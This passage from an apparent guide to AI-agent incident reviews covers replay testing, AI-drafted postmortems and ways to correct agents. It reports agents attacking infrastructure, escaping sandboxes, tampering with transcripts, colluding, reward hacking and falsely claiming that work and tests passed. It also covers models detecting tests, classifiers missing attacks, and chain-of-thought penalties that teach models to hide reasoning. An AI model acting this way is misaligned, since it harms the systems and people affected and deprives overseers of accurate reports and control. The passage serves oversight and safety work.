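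Another possible explanation for this result is that, without a target, the agent stopped early because it had nothing left to do. The team could keep the target, add a sentence allowing the agent to stop and report that it can't free enough space safely, and run another 20 replays. If the deletions fall again, the problem is that the agent had a target but no option to report that it couldn't meet it safely. If they don't, the agent may be treating permission to clean up as permission to delete anything.

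A team that tries a dozen edits will probably find one that looks impressive by chance. The team should rerun that edit on fresh replays before including it in the report.

### Retired models and models that notice a test

These tests require the original model, but vendors retire old versions, and a successor is a poor substitute. When Anthropic ran other models from the point where its internal research model began attacking neighboring machines, Opus 4.6 declined to proceed in about 85 percent of replays. Opus 4.7, the next version, almost never did. A team that replayed an Opus 4.7 incident on Opus 4.6 could have concluded that the original action was a fluke.

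Reviewers should therefore check the model's retirement date when they open the review, and run the replays before they settle the rest of the analysis. If the model has already been retired, they can ask the vendor to run a few replays if it still has the model. If that isn't possible, the review should list the explanation as untested. Replays on the new model are still worth running, but they show only whether the company's current agent would do the same thing.

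A model may also notice that the situation is artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their main incident replays for this reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent, and the other models in less than 10 percent.

A model that concludes nothing in the exercise is real may act worse than it would in real work, while one that concludes somebody is testing its conduct may act better. The researchers therefore hesitate to credit the low attack rates of newer Claude models to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterward what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct in 45 percent of its answers.

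A deployer has an advantage here because it can give the model real results recorded during the incident. It should still count the replays in which the model mentions a test or simulation and report them separately. It should not discard the harmful ones, because Mythos 5 also described the real internet as a test or simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed such awareness in 0.76 percent of cases in ordinary internal use.

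### Finding the failing step automatically

In a transcript with 2,000 actions, reviewers have to decide where to start a replay. Several research groups are trying to automate that choice. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The paper's best method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures don't describe current tools.

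The labels were also a weakness, because they depended on somebody's judgment after the event. In newer collections, researchers insert the errors themselves. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes Aegis-Bench, which has 9,533 failed runs with inserted errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 such runs. The makers of Who&When Pro inserted one controlled error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which step caused the failure.

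However, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and many Aegis-Bench tasks are mathematics and coding problems with a known right answer. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server while completing its task has not failed by that standard. A tool that has to name one step will also miss conditions outside the transcript. For PocketOS, it might correctly pick the deletion request, which everyone had already found, but it could not point to the missing delay in Railway's interface.

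Reviewers can still reasonably use such a tool to get a short list of steps to check. They can test each suggestion by correcting the step it names and replaying the run from there. If the harm still occurs in most replays, the tool probably picked the wrong step, or the run could have reached the same result in other ways.

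## Use AI agents to investigate incidents and draft reviews

After an incident, AI agents now gather logs, build timelines, propose causes, suggest fixes and write the first draft of the review, sometimes before anyone on the team is awake. Finding the failing step is a small part of this work.

### What agents do now

*AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes smaller platform teams using agents to find root causes and speed up patching. Most research agents handle one stage of an incident, according to *SRE-Marathon* (2026), but some systems cover everything from detection to repair.

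The Amazon team that runs the service behind Kiro, the coding agent in the disputed AWS outage, uses Kiro to investigate its own alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later that narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

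A dispatcher program starts a separate agent for each ticket. The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks and opens the one that fits. It hands routine searches to cheaper models. It puts ambiguous questions to models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Every claim it posts links to the query behind it. It has read-only access to the AWS accounts, and 96.9 percent of its tool calls only read data.

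This kind of agent is most useful for tedious comparisons. A week earlier, an alarm had seemed to indicate a capacity shortage affecting a whole model. The agent matched every error to a routing record and found that 96.5 percent came from just two of the service's isolated sections. An engineer could have made this comparison, but probably not across dozens of accounts on a weekend night.

For the written review, *What does using AI for post-mortems actually mean?* from incident.io, which sells incident management software, recommends using AI to assemble the timeline, write a first draft, spot gaps and find similar past incidents. It sensibly treats working out why the contributing factors came together as a different kind of task.

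### How well agents find causes

OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, contains 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of recorded data. A model has to identify which component failed, when, and why. The best agent originally solved about 11 percent of the cases, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), and *DataTrace* (November 2026) reports that strong models still solve well under half. *ITBench* (Jha et al.) reported a similar early result, with agents resolving 11.4 percent of its reliability scenarios.

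Newer benchmarks use different tasks and stricter scoring. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) give agents recorded data. *SREGym* (2026) and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) put agents in live systems that researchers have broken on purpose. The current ITBench-AA score comes from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

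| Benchmark | Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA 2.0 | Diagnose 500 recorded failures | Naming exactly the right set of causes | 20.7 percent on average across 11 models |
| ITBench-AA | Diagnose 59 recorded failures | Naming every cause, with a penalty for wrong additions | 56.2 percent for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SREGym | Diagnose faults in live test systems | Correct diagnosis | 38.1 to 72.6 percent, depending on agent and model |
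| Incident-Arena | Repair 20 live systems | The service recovers, the repair lasts and nothing else suffers | 64.3 percent for the best configuration |

These percentages aren't comparable across benchmarks because the scoring differs so much. In ITBench-AA, an agent that misses any true cause gets zero for that attempt, and an agent that names the only true cause plus one wrong one gets half. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that in long investigations, agents often lost points by also listing side effects, or the tool that had injected the fault, as causes. Agents score best on this test by naming only the true causes, but an incident review should also include contributing factors such as a missing safeguard or a slow alarm. A good score therefore doesn't show that an agent can write a good list of contributing factors.

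In a review, a correct answer also needs to rest on the right evidence. Fang and colleagues found that agents named at least one correct service in 76.0 percent of cases but traced a verified path from that service to the symptoms in only 61.5 percent, so about one in five of these partly correct answers lacked a correct explanation. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports a similar gap. A lucky answer may be enough to restore service, but a review that traces the wrong path can lead to corrective actions in the wrong place.

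Agents also get distracted. *SREGym* reports that adding unrelated problems lowered the diagnosis rate for every combination of agent and model. In several cases, agents found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the distraction they were pursuing. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that OpenRCA's own agent often left files unread and chose the first anomaly it detected. This looks a lot like the "root cause seduction" that affects human investigators. Reviewers who want a checklist of such mistakes can use the 12 types that Kim, Yun and Lee (2026) drew from 1,675 agent runs, or the 16 in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026).

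Few studies compare agents with people. InfoQ (2025) describes one in which engineers correctly diagnosed 62 percent of failures and three models 44 to 58 percent, but the study had only eight scenarios and the models are now old. In a newer test of database repair that Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators safely fixed 93.4 percent of problems and the best automated system fixed 17.9 percent. Neither result shows whether a current agent is better than an experienced engineer at finding causes.

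Alex Palcuie works on reliability at Anthropic and has no obvious reason to undersell Claude. In his conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), he says the model is superhuman at reading logs but still confuses correlation with causation. AI Productivity quotes him calling its postmortems "an 80 percent story that's pretty, it's readable and convincing". The 80 percent is an impression, not a measurement, but the worry is that readers can't tell which parts are wrong.

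### Vendors' speed claims

Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) says that the company's AI assistant found a root cause in eight minutes, while its on-call engineers took 28. The cause was an AI-generated database query that had passed human review. The comparison is believable, but it covers only one incident, chosen by a company that was launching the assistant. The engineers were also reverting changes and restarting machines during those 28 minutes.

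Datadog makes a broader claim. In *How we built an AI SRE agent*, Shan and Ratchford write that the company's agent helps teams cut the time to resolution "by up to 95%". That is the best case, so a buyer still doesn't know the typical reduction. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) argues that average recovery time is a misleading measure, and that people close incidents too early once it becomes a target.

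A useful trial would include every incident over several months, with and without the agent. It would also count wrong diagnoses and the time engineers lost following them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol investigates an incident it took part in

The best-documented case of agents doing most of the reading is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and colleagues had six days to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They gave this work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth of free credits.

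The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to understand, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but transcript excerpts made little sense without a lot of context, so they relied on the agents' judgment more than they wanted to.

Some of the errors were basic. While making an early chart, one agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified tool calls missed even those by the agent that had started the main message board. Results also depended heavily on the search instructions. One search found that at least 20 percent of the agents being investigated were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser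 definitions put the figure at around 50 percent.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-looking description. Sol's write-up did not spell out that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent of the same kind to look again, and it made the analysis worse by replying that the first account may have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

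The investigators also had reason to be cautious about Sol's analysis because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running Sol. They could not rule out that Sol had lied, or that reading about agents colluding had made it more inclined to collude. They noticed no specific lie but weren't confident they would have caught one. Sol could have made the errors they describe without lying, and a consistently charitable reader would distort the findings even if it were honest.

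Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but they say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading at a normal speed for 40 hours a week would need about 30 years to read them all.

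This argument is much weaker for a company investigating one run of 200 actions, which an engineer can read in an afternoon. In that case, it makes more sense for the engineer to read the transcript first and then use an agent to look for anything they missed.

The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead an investigating agent, as it misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. The agent should therefore judge the actions before it reads that reasoning.

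Safety filters can also obstruct an investigation. The investigators' work initially set off filters designed to stop cyberattacks, and OpenAI had to give them access without the filters. Fu and colleagues also encountered occasional refusals in their repair tests. A deployer should find out before an emergency whether its investigating agent will read evidence of a break-in.

### What people lose when they don't write the review

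Engineers can discover what they don't understand about an incident by writing the report. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), Hochstein argues that they lose this opportunity when an LLM generates the report. An engineer explaining why a queue filled up may realize halfway through the paragraph that the explanation doesn't work, but may accept a smooth generated paragraph on the same subject without questioning it.

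A finished draft can also make interviews and group discussions seem unnecessary. An agent can read everything people typed during an incident, but it can't find out from a chat log why someone hesitated, or which alarm they ignored because it was usually wrong. When people from several teams discuss these things, they also learn how their colleagues think the system works.

Still, as incident.io points out, exhausted teams often skip the preparation altogether, and a team that would otherwise have written nothing is better off with a draft timeline. The team could spend the time saved on interviews, but a manager would probably have to insist on that.

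At Amazon, some lessons now go into files for agents. Somarouthu explains that the system stores each correction an engineer makes and gives it to every future session, and that the agent drafts new playbooks for people to review. This is a good way to prevent repeated mistakes, but it can also spread a bad lesson to every session. Somarouthu admits that the capture process once accepted whatever text was pending. Engineers still need to know what the files contain to notice when one is wrong.

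Practice may be the hardest thing to replace when agents investigate incidents. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies" of automation. Automation takes over the routine work, so operators get less practice, but it leaves them the unusual problems, which require the most skill. Kalache recommends simulations like the ones airline pilots do regularly. The crew of TransAsia Flight 235 misidentified an engine problem that the aircraft was designed to survive, and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning.

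Kalache predicts that average resolution times will fall while complex incidents take longer. This is plausible, but Kalache gives no data for it and works at Rootly, which has helped develop incident simulations. If the prediction is right, the average could be misleading. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents that take an hour each and five hard ones that take four hours each. If agents cut the routine ones to ten minutes but the hard ones grow to 12 hours, the average falls by about a third, from 69 minutes to 46, even though the hard ones take three times as long.

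### Should agents be on call first?

Boris Tane, whom Hochstein quotes at length, wants agents to respond to alerts first. They would investigate, fix what they can and page a person only for something "genuinely novel," with the evidence already gathered. Most alerts are routine, and waking an engineer for each one is expensive and unpleasant. Tane has started a company around this idea but doubts that most teams will adopt it.

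Hochstein accepts that agents will often succeed. A system that has to handle many different situations needs complex controls, and agents are complex enough, at least in principle. But that complexity makes their behavior hard to predict when they fail. Hochstein predicts incidents in which a failed repair makes things worse, and people might even have to counteract changes that agents keep making.

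The disagreement depends mostly on whether an agent can recognize when it can't handle an incident. The results from Incident-Arena are not encouraging. Fu and colleagues counted 595 runs of tasks with several faults in which the agent carried out only part of the repair, and in 549 of them it declared the work complete. Even when agents took every necessary step, about 41 percent of the runs failed, often because the agent stopped before the service had recovered or kept changing settings that were already right. The highest reasoning setting raised the success rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 percent, at more than twice the cost.

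These tests measured repairs rather than decisions about when to page someone, so they don't refute Tane. But they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the agent's own confidence to trigger the page. It would be safer to page someone after a set time or based on an independent check of the service. A company could reasonably start with an arrangement like the Amazon team's, where an agent with mostly read-only access investigates first and a person decides. It can then allow the agent to make specific repairs that are easy to undo, and give people a tested way to cut off the agent's access.

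An agent that attempted a repair should not draft the review of it. Its account can go into the evidence along with everyone else's.

### A drafting procedure

1. Interview the people involved before they see a draft. Ask what they saw, what they expected and what they considered doing. A fluent account can easily influence their memories.
2. Give the drafting agent read-only copies of the preserved records. Have it log which signals it used, which hypotheses it considered, why it chose one and how confident it was. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a similar rule for Google's agents.
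3. If the incident involved an agent, have the drafter record what that agent did and what resulted before it reads the reasoning text.
4. Require a link from every factual claim to a specific log line, transcript step or interview note. Causal claims need evidence for each step between the cause and the harm. Remove any claim that has no support, or label it as a guess.
5. Use a different model as a second reader, preferably from another company and not one that was involved in the incident. Ask it to find contradictions and omissions in the draft. Disagreement is a reason to look again, but agreement proves little, because two models can make the same mistake.
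6. Have a person write the analysis of causes in their own words, using the timeline and the interviews. If they can't explain a step without copying the draft, the team needs to investigate further.
7. Check every claim that supports a main finding, and a random sample of the rest. Then pick some records at random and see whether the draft deals with them correctly.
8. State which model drafted which parts, what people checked and how many errors they corrected.

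For a small incident, one engineer can do most of this in an hour or two and skip the second model, but the interviews and links are still worth keeping.

### A worked check with invented numbers

Suppose an AI customer service agent paid refunds to people who were not entitled to them, and another agent drafted the review. The draft has 252 factual claims, 12 of which support the main findings. Two engineers check all 12 and find nothing wrong. They then pick 60 of the other 240 claims at random, open the linked records and find that three are incorrect.

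At that rate, the 180 unchecked claims probably contain about nine more errors, though the 95 percent range is one to 27. The engineers find that two of the three errors occurred because the drafting agent read times in the payment company's log as UTC when they were in local time. Thirty of the unchecked claims also rely on that log, so the engineers check all 30 and correct seven.

That leaves 150 unchecked claims. The engineers check 60 of these at random and find no errors. They can be 95 percent confident that no more than five of the remaining 90 are wrong.

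They have checked 162 claims, which takes about eight hours at three minutes each. Checking the whole draft would take nearly 13 hours, so a careful team might do that instead. Sampling saves far more time on a document as long as the analysis from the Hugging Face investigation. If a random sample of 60 claims contains no errors, that implies an error rate below about 5 percent, however long the document is.

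Checking a draft's claims doesn't reveal what it left out. According to the draft, the agent paid 310 improper refunds, and the linked query does return 310. The engineers therefore check 50 of the 4,000 refunds that the draft treats as proper and find two that the company should not have paid. This suggests that the draft missed about 160 improper refunds, with a range from 20 to almost 550. The query covered only one of the company's two payment accounts.

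The engineers correct the query and recount. In a note at the top of the review, they name the model that wrote the draft and report that they checked 162 of the draft's 252 claims, corrected ten, and replaced the refund total after finding that the draft had omitted an account.

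## Judge whether the agent's behavior can be corrected

Once reviewers have explained what an agent did, someone will usually propose correcting the agent. This can mean telling it to act differently during the current run, writing an instruction that later runs will load, changing the harness or the model version, or training the model, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). A finding of "correct the agent" is incomplete until it names one of these, because different people can make each correction and some last much longer than others.

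| Correction | Who can make it | How long it lasts | How far it reaches | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent during the run | The operator, or a monitor that can interrupt | Until the run ends, and sometimes only a few steps | That run | The agent drifts back to its earlier plan. |
| Write a rule or a memory | The deployer, or the product vendor for the main system prompt | Until somebody edits or deletes it | Every run that loads the text | The agent overlooks the rule, or applies it where it does harm. |
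| Change the harness or the model version | The product vendor, or the deployer through settings, permissions and its own checks | Until the next update | Every action that passes through the changed part | The agent finds a route the check doesn't cover, or the new model has different faults. |
| Train the model | The model vendor, or anyone who can train an open-weight model | As long as that version stays in use | Every customer and task, often beyond the behavior in question | The model learns something close to the intended lesson. |

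At PocketOS, nobody could have corrected the agent during the run, because the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS could have written a rule against deleting storage volumes, which would have helped as long as its agents followed it. An approval step in Cursor would have protected every customer who left it on. Only Anthropic could have trained Claude to check what a volume holds before deleting it.

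### Corrections during the run

Telling an agent to stop is mainly useful while the harm is still going on, and the effect can wear off quickly. For example, the scope reminder that Anthropic tried on Mythos 5 stopped the model in 90 percent of replays at first, but in only 55 percent after a single turn of the model's own work.

Agents often respond to a correction by promising not to repeat the mistake. But the promise is lost when the run ends unless the harness saves it, and compaction may drop it sooner. An operator who sees an agent doing damage should therefore end the run or revoke its access, and leave explanations until later.

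### How reliably agents follow written rules

Developers usually try to make a correction last by adding a line to a rule file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that a coding agent reads when it starts work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78 percent said they had changed their rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding a prohibition. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) summarizes research showing that many projects configure their agents only through rule files.

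Agents follow these rules most of the time. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on realistic coding jobs with 25 to 35 rules each, spread across the system prompt, project files, tool descriptions and other sources of instructions. The models followed 72.1 to 85.9 percent of the rules that applied, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best.

An agent may comply with a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway. On rules that went against the models' usual behavior, compliance ranged from 66.1 to 78.6 percent. That was about 12 points lower on average than on the remaining rules, a gap the overall score understates because these rules make up about half of it. The lower range is the relevant one for a review, because people write a rule after an incident when the agent didn't behave that way by default. Newer models may do better, and the rules mostly concerned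 things like code style and workflow, but a failure rate of one in five is high for a rule meant to prevent a second incident.

Compliance can also fade during a job. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions in which Claude Code was supposed to begin every function with a fixed comment, an easily understood rule. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 percent with each additional function, which at a steady rate would take an agent from 90 percent compliance to about 83 percent ten functions later. Much of the drop, however, came within the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, and it appeared in two of the three tasks long enough to show it, so the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight.

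Sometimes an agent does damage by obeying a rule. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks with and without a 278-word rules file. One rule was to add idempotency keys, labels that let a payment system recognize a repeated request and avoid charging twice. Another was to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for them. Three agents left the keys out and scored almost the same as they had without the file. OpenAI's Codex CLI added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. It scored 100 percent with a neutral file of the same length, so the file's length didn't cause the drop.

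In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI also reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although its code had failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it had written itself did pass. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict between the two rules, and the hidden tests happened to follow the task, so another tester might have marked the same code as correct. An organization can easily create a similar conflict if it adds a rule after an incident without rereading the old ones.

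### What happens as rules pile up

A team that adds a rule after every incident will soon have a long list, and models often fail to meet many requirements at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 requirements. With eight requirements, a model that met each one about 41 percent of the time met all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. If success on each requirement were independent, the rate would be below 0.1 percent, but 5.7 percent is still low. Even the strongest model fell below 50 percent at seven requirements.

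Other tests used longer lists. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and the share of essays that followed every rule had reached its lowest level by 80 rules. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that each doubling of the list does about the same harm, so going from 10 rules to 20 would do as much harm as going from 40 to 80. That is a reason to be strict about additions while the list is still short. The problem used to be much worse. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 kept to a line-length limit 97 percent of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2 percent when there were five others.

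McMillan found no such penalty. Neither lengthening the rule file from 25 to 500 lines nor putting a contradictory rule in a second file made a detectable difference. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because McMillan tracked one very simple rule, while Vasileva and *Prompt Design at Scale* tested whether a model could satisfy every rule together. A long file probably won't stop an agent from following the easiest rule in it. But an agent that follows each of 39 rules 98 percent of the time will follow all of them only about 45 percent of the time, if its failures are independent.

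*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 code repositories and found a median of 39 instructions. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in wholesale rewrites, after which the files started growing again. Outside those rewrites, people were less likely to delete an instruction the longer it had been there.

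Chakrabarti thinks unneeded rules stay because people forget why they exist and are afraid to remove them. Taking a rule out may not show whether it is needed. If two rules prevent the same failure, each looks unnecessary while the other is in place, and checking 39 instructions for such overlaps could mean testing about 550 billion combinations. Chakrabarti proposes writing the reason beside each rule, in a comment that the agent never sees. In simulations where AI models maintained the list, these comments reduced the surplus over the necessary size from 211 percent to 1.4 percent. The agents met 44 percent of their hidden requirements with or without the comments, so the comments did not make them more reliable in this test.

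Rules may also outlast the problem they were written for. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures, nearly all of them over six weeks, in a personal repository whose rule text tripled from 4,921 to 15,122 words. Replaying five of the failures with and without their fixes took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. This may be because a newer model no longer makes the mistake, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the three replays tested a written rule by removing it, and a failure that still happens a third of the time would not appear in any of three runs about 30 percent of the time.

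The agent declined the fifth task every time because it had another rule to put off inessential work when a deadline was close, and the copied files contained old deadlines that looked urgent. Teams should expect side effects like this when they give agents general rules about priorities.

Merging rules and loading only the relevant ones keeps each run's list short. The system in *AgentGuard* (2026) condenses 461 recorded failures into 15 guardrails and picks from them according to the task. However, a guardrail can't help if the system fails to load it.

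### Changing the harness

A check in the harness works whether or not the model follows its instructions. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check. With the check, the harness rejected the change and the agent fixed the counts in both completed runs. A written rule about time estimates made no difference to an older model, which overestimated in two of three runs both with the rule and without it. These samples are tiny, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites a larger benchmark, ContextCov, in which turning written instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67.0 to 88.3 percent.

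Checks also have gaps. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's filter for destructive commands missed one when an extra option changed the order of the words, and it blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 rule files and estimated that only 4 to 16 percent of their security rules had a matching control built into Claude Code. For the rest, a deployer has to build a check or rely on the model to follow the rule.

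The largest reported effect of a harness comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt instead of the lightweight prompts it uses for research models. If the result holds up, much of the behavior can be corrected without retraining.

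OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs, and the word "can" suggests that a hundredfold is the best case. Its report names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. The comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear which caused the difference. The comparison covered one hacking exercise and no ordinary customer tasks, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents could find messages from other agents, as they could in July.

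Making a harmful behavior a hundred times rarer may not be enough when many agents work at once. If 600 of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack the infrastructure around them, about six still would. Even one agent can affect the rest, as in July, when a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for all the others.

A harness that restrains one model may restrain another much less. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a classifier checks proposed actions before they run. Anthropic applied auto mode to the transcripts of its own incidents and found that it would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's, possibly because that attack looked like a normal hacking exercise. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack when blocked, while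 Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action.

### Changing the model version

Deployers can also switch to another model. To see how much this would help, Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulations, where an automated auditor simulated the model's environment and tried to provoke bad behavior. In one scenario, the model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, it was given software tasks that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

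| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 percent | 56 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 percent | 70 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 percent | 48 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 percent | 35 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 percent | 59 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 percent | 26 percent |
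| Claude Opus 5 | 31 percent | 15 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 percent | 0 percent |

Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 reduced the rate of serious harm in the hacking exercise from roughly 80 percent to 30 percent. That is a large improvement, but an employee who still did serious harm in three of ten such situations would not usually be considered corrected. An upgrade can also make behavior worse. Opus 4.8 did more harm in this exercise than Opus 4.7, and Mythos 5 did far more than either. The ranking of the models also depends on the scenario. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst across all the replications, but its chart of sandbox escapes shows Sonnet 4.6 doing worse.

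These percentages don't predict what the models do in ordinary work. The auditor was looking for bad behavior, and in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The figures are more useful for comparing models and for showing that a version change needs testing on the behavior that caused the incident.

### What the vendors found in training

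Vendors train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many practice tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. If the model earns a reward in an unintended way, which researchers call reward hacking, training reinforces that behavior too.

When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models in the Hugging Face incident, it found several cases where agents were rewarded after getting around limits on their access. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator access, changed the time and was also rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the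 main model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to join the discussion, so part of the difference may come from the extra time they spent on tasks they couldn't finish.

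This is good evidence that hopeless tasks brought out the behavior in July. The evidence about training is weaker, since the rates could have risen during training just because the model was becoming more capable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR recommends ablation tests, in which a company removes part of the training data to see whether the behavior changes.

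Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 practice environments with known opportunities to cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight production models did. Rewarded cheating can therefore produce this kind of attack, at least in a simulation, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it produced the real one.

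Anthropic looked for a single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one. Mild forms of such reasoning appeared in 3.4 percent of practice runs early in training and 2.0 percent late, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. In about 0.025 percent of practice runs, concentrated in computer tasks whose intended solution was broken, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. The setting was simulated, and Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one.

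The best lead is a type of training task that Anthropic left out of the released Mythos 5. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns the reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with some early tasks of this type and one without them, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable, but now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers went back to a midpoint in Mythos 5's training and continued with a broader set of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). This is more convincing than a comparison between generations of models because both models started from the same point, although the scores come from 12 simulated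 scenarios.

### Why a patch can miss the cause

In one harmless case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that a reward signal had favored answers that mentioned them, and that the habit spread beyond the optional "Nerdy" personality where it was most common. OpenAI retired the personality in March, and the mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Reviewers who checked only that model would have concluded that the problem was fixed. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned the creatures even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, and for GPT-5.5 in Codex it added an instruction to the prompt.

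When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. A rollback can be done before anyone knows the cause, which mattered here because no single change was clearly to blame. But it also discards the update's improvements, and it works only when the fault is new and a good earlier version still exists. OpenAI also had to understand how the changes had combined before releasing the next update, or it could have repeated the mistake.

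Training a model to correct one fault can create another. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to earn it by adding excessive disclaimers. The model had also begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the practice tasks.

When a transcript contains alarming reasoning, a review can encourage an especially harmful patch, which is to penalize the model for writing that reasoning. The model may then learn to leave such reasoning out while acting the same way, and the next review will have less evidence. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought for this reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

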